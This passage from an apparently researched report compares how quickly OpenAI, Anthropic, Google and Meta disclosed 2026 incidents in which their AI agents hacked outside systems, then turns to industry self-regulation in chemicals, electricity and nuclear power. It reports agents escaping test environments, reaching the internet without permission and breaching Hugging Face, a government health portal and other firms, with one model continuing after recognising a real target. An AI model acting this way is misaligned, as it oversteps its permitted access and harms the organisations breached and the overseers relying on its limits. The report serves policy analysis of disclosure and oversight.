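| Google | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Meta | Unknown | By late July | Unknown | By 26 August | Apparently Meta |

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives the dates for that case, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives them for Anthropic's own cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests that led to the Anthropic, Google and Meta breaches. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing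 AI hacks*, Irregular told the developers involved in late July. Meta had spoken publicly by 26 August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentioned its case.

The lags below follow from these dates.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
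| Anthropic | 85 to 114 days for the earliest event | 3 days | 6 days |
| Google | 7 to 13 weeks | Unknown | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | About 5 weeks at most |

The Medicare lag from breach to notice was 83 days in Australian time. The press often gives it as 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, but that figure combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

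### Late discovery

In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months. The company told two of the three organisations within three days of finding it, but had trouble reaching the third. A developer can't withhold an incident it doesn't know about, so these long totals are poor evidence of strategic delay.

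But a developer partly controls when it discovers something. On 26 May, agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed access of this kind. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The attack on Hugging Face came after these warnings, so OpenAI couldn't have reported it in June, but might have prevented it.

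Outsiders had little chance to check the earlier warnings or the discovery on 19 July. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the independent groups that reviewed the incident, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

There is some evidence that OpenAI didn't at first know its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI got in touch that day to ask about the attack's effects. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers. A company trying to hide its role probably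 wouldn't have contacted Hugging Face with these requests.

Searching for old incidents is also expensive, which gives developers another reason not to look. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of past agent activity, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Live monitoring makes discovery much faster. OpenAI now has an alarm that sounds when a model in training uses the internet in an unapproved way, and this allowed it to tell the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

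### Late disclosure

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell the agency that runs the portal. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave a similar explanation to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, but said the company had learned that it is better to warn people even with partial information.

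This explanation is plausible, because OpenAI was searching through billions of training and test runs at the time. However, it had acted quickly in July. On 5 July, its staff found that agents had taken over software made by another company, JFrog, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. The difference in speed could be because software companies have a long-established routine for such reports, or because a flaw in JFrog's product was less embarrassing to OpenAI than a breach of a government website.

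The notice was also weak. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. A rule that measures when a developer sends a notice would not count the delay after the email, which was partly the government's fault.

Another two weeks passed before the public heard about the breach, and the delay was not entirely OpenAI's choice. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before ministers were ready. But on 16 September OpenAI published reports on six incidents, and Tom's Hardware noted that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them.

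Google's case looks more like a decision to stay silent. It told the three companies and federal authorities about the breaches but made no public statement until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google said the events didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised its mistake.

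Google had also benefited from its rivals' openness. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Irregular then alerted the other developers before the end of the month. The dates suggest, but don't prove, that Google learned about its own breaches through this chain of disclosures. Google then made no public disclosure of its own for seven weeks.

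This is the closest of the five cases to free-riding, but it isn't a clear one. Irregular had already warned the other developers and says it fixed the fault, so they might have learned little from a prompt announcement by Google. An announcement would still have helped the public and governments see how widespread the problem was. On 30 July, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* could identify only two developers with such breaches, and it warned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. By then, Google already knew about a third developer or was about to find out.

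### Legal deadlines

Three sets of rules give deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but they would have made little difference to most of these cases because they define incidents too narrowly or began to apply too recently.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | In force in summer 2026? | Cases it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes | Possibly Hugging Face |
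| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | Yes, with fines possible from August 2026 | Possibly all five under the Act, but Meta didn't sign the code |

California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or that result from a catastrophic risk, and no known breach fits either description. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking rather than of deception, but OpenAI could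 argue that breaking through a barrier isn't deception. New York's law largely follows SB 53's definition, so its shorter deadline would not help with breaches like Medicare's even after the law takes effect.

The European rules are broader. Under the code, the five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved. It is less clear whether the duties cover a model that a developer uses only internally and hasn't put on the European market, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Reports to the EU's AI Office are confidential, so a developer may have met the deadline without the public knowing.

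If all three deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the European code and 27 August under California's. Its email of 10 September came 26, 24 and 14 days after those dates. Even meeting the New York deadline would have cut the time between breach and notice only from 83 days to 57, because the deadline runs from discovery. Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July, one day after the European deadline for that incident, but it had already told two of the victims and may have told the AI Office too.

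These laws require a developer to report to the government, but not to warn its victims or rivals. A developer could meet every deadline and still leave its rivals exposed to the same fault.

OpenAI's own reporting framework, published on 16 September, is stricter in some ways. OpenAI promises to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Incidents that affect other organisations go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have no fixed deadline. There are good reasons to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, but OpenAI could still have promised to notify the victim within a set number of hours.

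### Money and valuations

Irregular's tests offer the fairest comparison of early and late disclosure. Anthropic, Google and Meta all had breaches connected with these tests and knew about them by the end of July. Anthropic published within a week, Meta within about five weeks and Google after seven or more.

By staying silent, Google avoided some bad publicity in August, when OpenAI was in the news for the Hugging Face attack. By the time Google's breaches became public, three rivals had disclosed similar ones, which made Google's less surprising. But Google also drew criticism that Anthropic had avoided, because observers rejected Google's claim that the breaches weren't worth disclosing. We can't tell from this whether Google gained or lost customers.

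Anthropic faced greater disruption after it found its breaches. It suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these moves started in April, months before the company disclosed anything. The pauses were mostly part of repairing the problem, and a careful company would have made them even if it had disclosed nothing. Disclosure may have made it harder to get by with a less disruptive repair.

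Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly afterwards. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of almost 150 per cent.

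Mowshowitz offers explanations for this slowdown other than the July disclosures. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, one model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI released a strong competitor. He thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI. The Medicare breach became public only a week before the quarter ended, so OpenAI's results for those months can't show what its late disclosure cost.

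Anthropic's openness doesn't seem to have scared off investors. In late September, Reuters reported that the company could raise as much as $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. We don't know what the valuation would have been if Anthropic had kept quiet. Share prices don't help compare developers either, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that summer. Google's parent company and Meta did, but they earn most of their money from advertising.

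### Investigations

Prompt disclosure didn't protect OpenAI from investigation. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack two days after detecting suspicious activity. Five weeks later, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. California later sued OpenAI, drawing partly on what the company had disclosed.

OpenAI was late to tell Australia that its agent had hacked a government health portal. Australia set up a taskforce to consider whether the company had broken the law, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay as well as the breach. He noted that "it took until September 10" for the government to hear anything, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia would probably have investigated even if OpenAI had reported the breach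 promptly, but OpenAI could have avoided the anger about the delay.

On 30 September, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry covered both companies that had disclosed quickly and companies that had disclosed slowly. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, neither early nor late disclosure can have caused it.

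If regulators investigate the whole industry regardless of who spoke first, developers will face questions whether they disclosed early or late. What a developer has already published could still affect how the FTC treats it, but that won't be clear until the inquiry ends.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors what could hurt its business, so Anthropic's prospectus is a useful source on how delay could harm the company. It covers delayed models much more than delayed disclosures. Anthropic writes that customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, depends on new models, and that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

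This suggests a commercial reason to delay disclosure, largely separate from embarrassment. If announcing an incident forces a developer to pause, and the pause delays its next model, each week of silence could be worth a week of sales. Anthropic's pauses didn't stop it from releasing a new version of its Opus model in September, so the effect may have been small.

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the returns on safety spending unclear but says it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI. It gives no figures for either claim. It also warns that rivals may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

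Anthropic also warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the passage). This gives each developer a reason to warn the others privately, since their accidents would hurt it too. But it gives developers little reason to want a rival's incident made public, because the publicity can hurt them all. They might therefore share warnings among themselves and be content for the public not to know.

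A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company expects. Lawyers list risks partly to protect the company if those risks come true, and Anthropic has reasons to present its caution as good business.

### What early disclosure brought

Early disclosure had benefits. By reporting its own breaches, Anthropic could describe them in its own words, as mistakes in setting up the tests rather than failures of alignment. It could also point out that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. Google made a similar point about Gemini, but it sounded more like an excuse because a newspaper had already broken the story.

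OpenAI's prompt contact with Hugging Face also seems to have kept the two companies on good terms. They investigated the attack together, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in OpenAI's (2026) statement of 21 July. In Australia, by contrast, Kwon had to open his testimony with an apology and acknowledge that the company needed to rebuild trust, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. OpenAI therefore had a much better reception when it disclosed quickly, although it was dealing with a business partner in that case and with a government and an angry public in Australia.

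Trust may also matter when governments write the rules. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and Information Age says the Medicare breach gave the government more reason to pass an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI now supports mandatory disclosure, which Kwon said would set clear expectations. Governments would probably trust its advice more if it had already shown that its voluntary system worked. Any new law would also apply to developers that had nothing to do with the breach, so OpenAI's competitors could bear some of the consequences of its delay.

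There is less evidence that openness brings influence in Washington. Amodei's company had disclosed early and called for stronger safety measures, but when he asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate, the FTC chairman said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the chairman thought the companies might be trying to keep out competitors.

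### Incidents that nobody can count

Four developers are too few for a reliable comparison, and their incidents weren't equally serious. One of Anthropic's models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Google says that Gemini stopped each time. Google might have disclosed sooner if its model had behaved as Anthropic's did, so the difference in timing may reflect the incidents rather than the companies' policies. Rapid growth also makes comparison harder, because a developer could lose a tenth of its expected sales to a scandal and still report record revenue.

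The more basic problem is that we see only the incidents that somebody disclosed. Suppose 20 developers each have an incident. Ten disclose immediately and lose 10 each in sales and legal costs. The other ten keep quiet. Journalists expose three of them, who lose 30 each, and nobody learns about the other seven.

In this example, the ten developers that kept quiet lost 9 on average, slightly less than the 10 lost by those that disclosed early. With these numbers, keeping quiet leads to a smaller average loss whenever the chance of exposure is less than one in three. An outside researcher would find only that early disclosers lost 10 and late ones lost 30, and would conclude that waiting is a mistake. The known cases of late disclosure are mostly the ones that went badly for the developer, which makes waiting look worse than it is.

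The chance of exposure may have been low in the Medicare case, since Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. This is evidence that the company wasn't acting purely out of self-interest, because a company that was might have said nothing. But by September several states had told OpenAI to keep its documents, so staying silent was riskier than it would have been in June.

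The number of hidden incidents could be very large. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but only a few have a public timeline. Fladgate, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable limits, though many of these may be trivial. Even a developer that searches thoroughly can miss incidents. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July and found three, but had to report a fourth in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

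Public databases can't make up for developers' delays in disclosing incidents. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor collects its cases from news reports, so Google's breaches could not have appeared there until the press reported them.

### A better test

To find out whether developers benefit from delaying disclosure, researchers would need a record of incidents that doesn't depend on what developers choose to publish. Developers could report every incident and near miss to an independent body, which would keep the record confidential but give researchers access. Each report would include the dates of the event, the first warning, the confirmed discovery, the notice to those affected and any public statement.

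Recording the first warning separately would stop a developer from making its delay look shorter by discovering incidents late. Someone would also have to check that the record was complete, for example by searching a random sample of training logs for incidents the developer had left out. Embedded evaluators could do this if their terms allowed it.

Researchers should then compare incidents of similar severity. They should look at outcomes that an incident could plausibly affect, such as whether business customers renewed their contracts, rather than total revenue, which depends on too many other things. They would also need to follow the undisclosed incidents for several years, because some will surface only in a lawsuit or when an employee leaves.

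From January 2027, researchers with access to such a record could also use the New York law to compare incidents that just meet its definition with those that narrowly miss it. If developers started reporting the first group within days but still took months to disclose the second, that would suggest they could have acted faster all along. It wouldn't show that waiting benefited them, only that they preferred to wait when they weren't required to report sooner.

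Testing firms already have some of the necessary information. Irregular knows when it told each developer about the breaches, and it could publish those dates without identifying the victims. But Irregular is a poor choice to run the whole record, because the developers are its customers and the faults were partly in its own test environment.

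## Voluntary schemes in the chemical, electricity and nuclear industries

Researchers who study AI incidents depend on what developers choose to disclose. In the US chemical and electricity industries, large companies had to report pollution or fuel data to the government whether or not they belonged to a voluntary scheme, so researchers could compare members with non-members and, in electricity, early joiners with late ones.

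Companies in these schemes mainly promised to pollute less or operate more safely, and sharing information was a smaller part of what they agreed to. The schemes are better evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises than on whether they warn their rivals.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry lost the public's trust in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company's reputation depended partly on its competitors.

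In October 1989, the chemical industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

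Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but a decade later it had never done so. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust rules limit the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. AI developers could face the same limits if they tried to punish a member of their group for sharing information late.

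*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the programme reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox measured pollution by adding up each facility's emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a facility of the same size in the same line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size. Adjusting for facility size kept large companies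 from scoring worse merely because they made more chemicals.

Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, specialised in chemicals or had well-known names. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than similar companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that a dirty company could use membership as a "smoke screen", since outsiders couldn't easily tell dirty members from clean ones.

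Between 1990 and 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it didn't speed up members' improvement. The comparison with each company's own past depends on companies that joined or left during those years, so it also shows that late joiners didn't noticeably change their performance after joining.

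King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The table uses their estimates to show, in percentage points, how much the yearly reduction in total emissions increased after 1990.

| Comparison | Increase for non-members | Increase for members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, each compared with its own past | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Facilities | 13.1 | 5.7 |
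| Facilities, each compared with its own past | 19.3 | 10.7 |

King and Lenox write that members improved no faster after 1990 than before. The figures for companies are consistent with this. Members' individual facilities did improve faster after 1990, but their rate of improvement rose less than that of non-members' facilities.

King and Lenox suggest that the outsiders improved most because the programme drew attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, a company could escape this attention by joining and then doing little. Other explanations are less damning. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately and so looked dirtier at the start, or they may already have made the cheapest improvements. The analysis also explains less than 7 per cent of the variation in how quickly companies' scores improved.

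The evidence on voluntary schemes is more favourable for accidents than for emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) lists it among the studies that found benefits from such programmes. A chemical company may care more about preventing explosions than about reducing routine pollution, because an explosion can also destroy its own plant. AI developers might likewise cooperate more on dangers that threaten their own business than on harms that fall mostly on other people.

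The industry's reputation may also have benefited. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry formed a self-regulatory body. This is worrying in light of the emissions results, because a scheme that makes the public less likely to blame the whole industry for one company's accident also removes some of the pressure on the industry to improve.

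Companies lost little by waiting to join because the association couldn't limit all the benefits to its members. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that companies can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a careless company bears only part of the consequences. Companies had more reason to join if customers or campaigners noticed who was missing, but this pressure gave them no reason to do much once they had joined.

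### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox thought that independent checks might help. By October 2002, the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every Responsible Care member needed outside certification.

Third-party certification didn't produce a clear improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after its introduction, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136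 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

Certification may still have had a modest benefit, which would be hard to detect because accidents are rare. Members also knew about the overhaul before 2005, and if they improved while preparing for it, a comparison that starts with the deadline would miss part of the effect.

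Certification may also have had little effect because certifiers could confirm that a company had a management system without asking it to pollute less. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that successful programmes often use outside checks, but also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. An audit gives a company more reason to improve if a bad result has consequences.

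The auditors hired under the White House accord could have the same weakness if they only confirm that an AI developer has written internal controls. They would learn more by testing whether the controls stop a model that tries to get around them.

### The Climate Challenge programme

The most direct evidence on delay comes from American electricity companies. In 1993, President Clinton promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable emission permits. The industry feared regulation and offered voluntary cuts instead. The Department of Energy and the industry's national organisations signed a general agreement on Earth Day 1994, and individual companies could then join the Climate Challenge programme until 1999.

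Each company chose its own target for 2000 and agreed to report its progress every year. Companies faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time. By the end, the department had signed 124 agreements, which covered about 60 per cent of the industry's 1990 output.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 large investor-owned companies. It counts 62 as early joiners because they signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after helping to negotiate the terms. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 stayed out.

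Delmas and Montes-Sancho distinguish substantive cooperation, in which a company joins a scheme and makes real changes, from symbolic cooperation, in which it joins for the sake of its image and carries on as before. They argue that symbolic cooperation is common and that a simple choice between cooperating and free-riding leaves it out. They expected to find more of it among late joiners, who faced less scrutiny and could benefit from the reputation that the first members had built.

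They first estimated how likely each company was to join early, join late or stay out, based on characteristics such as its size and the politics of the states where it operated. They then tested whether these probabilities predicted how much carbon dioxide the company emitted per megawatt-hour of electricity from 1996 to 2000, accounting for other influences on emissions such as its use of fossil fuel and the age of its plants. They used the probabilities instead of companies' actual choices because the companies that chose to join might have had different emissions anyway.

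The early joiners were the more exposed companies. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, to spend more on regulatory cases and to be among their state's four largest sellers. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association. Before joining, they had invested more in air pollution controls than the other companies. Late joiners had invested less than even the companies that never joined.

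The table shows the main results for emissions, in tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

| Group | Estimated difference from companies that stayed out | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.055 | No |
| Early joiners | −0.486 | Yes |
| Late joiners | +0.194 | No |

Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners cooperated substantively and late joiners symbolically, and that the programme as a whole made no significant difference.

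Late joiners had good reasons to sign. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. A company could remove this complaint by signing. In October 1996, the department announced that members had promised large cuts. A company that joined later could therefore assume the programme would look successful without its help.

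The department offered one possible reward for acting early, suggesting that recorded cuts might count as credit if emission limits later became compulsory. This partly solves the problem that Beccherle and Tirole describe, in which parties hold back before negotiations to get better terms. Governments could similarly offer to count audits that AI developers complete now towards any future legal duty. The credit should depend on what the auditor could examine, or developers would have a reason to arrange many easy audits.

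Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early members tolerated symbolic members, which did little, because losing them could have weakened the agreement that was keeping regulation away. AI developers that want to show governments that voluntary action works may likewise prefer a long list of signatories to a short list of companies that keep their promises.

### How far the electricity result can be trusted

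The study has several weaknesses, and some of them affect its main conclusion.

The calculation measures the level of emissions, not the change. The early joiners may have been cleaner than other companies throughout the period, in which case the calculation would show lower emissions for them even if they had cut nothing after joining. Delmas and Montes-Sancho account for earlier investment in pollution controls, but this category includes scrubbers and tall smokestacks, which do little to reduce carbon dioxide.

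**The size of the effect is unclear.** Delmas and Montes-Sancho give the example of an average company that emits 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996, joins early and emits 0.204 tons in 2000. They call this a relative decrease of 14.1 per cent, but it is a fall of about 70 per cent. They get 0.204 by subtracting 0.486 from 0.69, where 0.486 is the estimated difference between a company that was certain to join early and one that was certain to stay out. The example therefore doesn't show how any company's emissions changed over the four years, and neither percentage is a safe estimate of what early joining achieved.

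The paper compares the emissions of early joiners and late joiners separately with those of companies that stayed out. It doesn't report a direct test of early against late joiners, though the two estimates are far enough apart that such a test might well have confirmed a difference.

The study had only 21 late joiners, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their estimate runs from about 0.24 tons below the outsiders to 0.63 tons above them. Late joiners could have made useful cuts that the study was too small to detect. The estimate is also for the group as a whole, so some may have cooperated substantively while others did nothing.

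The method works only if the characteristics that predict early joining don't affect emissions in some other way. But a company in a state with strong environmental politics might run cleaner plants whether or not it joined, so the effect of joining is hard to isolate.

This last problem also limits what the result implies about delay. If the companies that joined late were those that cared least, forcing them to join in March 1995 might only have made them symbolic members sooner. Wang and colleagues found that the first AI developers to sign the White House commitments had higher scores, and suspected something similar. In both cases, joining late is a useful warning sign about a company, but we can't say that the delay caused its poor performance.

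Delmas and Montes-Sancho also didn't measure profits or market share. Their study suggests that a company could join late, do little and still get whatever goodwill came with membership. It doesn't show that late joiners did better than early ones, which had more influence over the terms.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They had good reason to fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

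INPO checks much more than Responsible Care did in its first decade. Its inspection teams include people who work for other operators and know what a well-run plant looks like. INPO rates each plant and shares the ratings privately with the operators' chief executives, so the head of a company with a poorly rated plant has to face peers who know the rating. The ratings also affect a company's insurance, giving it a financial reason to improve before anything goes wrong.

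INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of an operator. The commission then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators took INPO seriously even though it kept most of its findings private, because an operator that ignored them risked losing its plant's income.

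A nuclear operator therefore had a strong reason not to wait. A company that put off repairs could expect a poor rating at the next inspection, and its competitors' good behaviour wouldn't protect it from the regulator. Operators were also less tempted to free-ride on information, because they had little to lose by telling each other how to avoid an accident. Regulation limited competition between operators, so a safer plant in another state wouldn't take their customers.

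Rees judged that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison, which weakens this evidence. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so plants would probably have become somewhat safer even without INPO. His account is more useful for explaining how private inspections can work than for estimating how much difference they made.

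The combination would be hard to reproduce for AI. The pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in outside evaluators, but those evaluators don't rate the companies on a common scale or show the results to rival chief executives. Six companies could arrange both fairly easily, but they would probably be more guarded than nuclear operators, since a detailed assessment of a model's dangers can also reveal how capable it is. A poor rating would also have less force without an authority that could act on it.

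### Threat indicators and members that only receive

Information sharing in cybersecurity is closer to what AI developers have promised. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared threat indicators (technical signs of an attack, such as a hostile internet address). The Department of Homeland Security distributed indicators through a free programme, Automated Indicator Sharing.

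Participants could receive indicators without contributing any. The law made sharing less risky, but a company that didn't share lost only a possible benefit to its reputation. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which reducing the risk of disclosure isn't enough by itself to get companies to share.

A participant that only receives information isn't always free-riding, because a small company may never see an attack that others haven't already reported. A useful audit would therefore go beyond counting members and establish how many had found something new and how many of those had passed it on.

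### Conditions that AI developers share

The table compares the three industrial schemes with the situation of AI developers at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care | Climate Challenge | INPO | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulated local markets | Limited by regulation | Strong |
| What outsiders could measure | Toxic emissions | Carbon dioxide emissions | Little, since ratings were private | Little beyond what companies publish |
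| Who checked members' performance | The members themselves, until certification | The government reviewed members' own reports | INPO's inspectors | Mostly the companies, with a few outside pilots |
| Strongest penalty for doing little | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | None | Closure of the plant by the regulator | None in most pledges, though fines are possible under some laws |

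AI developers have most in common with the early members of Responsible Care. Like those chemical companies, they compete for the same customers, depend partly on one another's reputations and have mostly judged their own compliance. But the chemical companies were easier to check, because the law already required them to report emissions in a standard form. If a programme for AI developers failed in the same way, outsiders might not find out.

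The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Responsible Care had well over 100 members, so a company could easily go unnoticed. In a group of six, the others would soon notice a company that never sent a warning. King and Lenox list INPO's small membership among the reasons it may have worked.

Political pressure also seems to work differently at different stages. In the Climate Challenge programme, it was associated with early joining, and AI developers also made many of their pledges while governments were considering new laws. But pressure to join is of limited use if the public loses interest once a company has signed. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest basing levels of membership on performance. An AI scheme could give full membership, and access to other members' less urgent findings, only to developers that had passed an outside inspection. Late joiners would have to show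 some work before receiving the benefits, and early joiners would lose full membership if they stopped doing the work.

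## How the incentives of firms differ from those of states

Governments could make rules for the chemical, electricity and nuclear companies if the companies' schemes failed. No authority has that power over states, which also put off admitting bad news. States have still reached agreements on nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and the ozone layer, and each agreement deals with delay differently.

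### Nuclear accidents, outbreaks and the ozone layer

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Other countries found out on 28 April, when instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the fallout. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. Moscow made a short announcement that evening, almost three days after the explosion. The delay was partly because Moscow itself learned late how serious the accident was, as local managers had played down the radiation in their reports.

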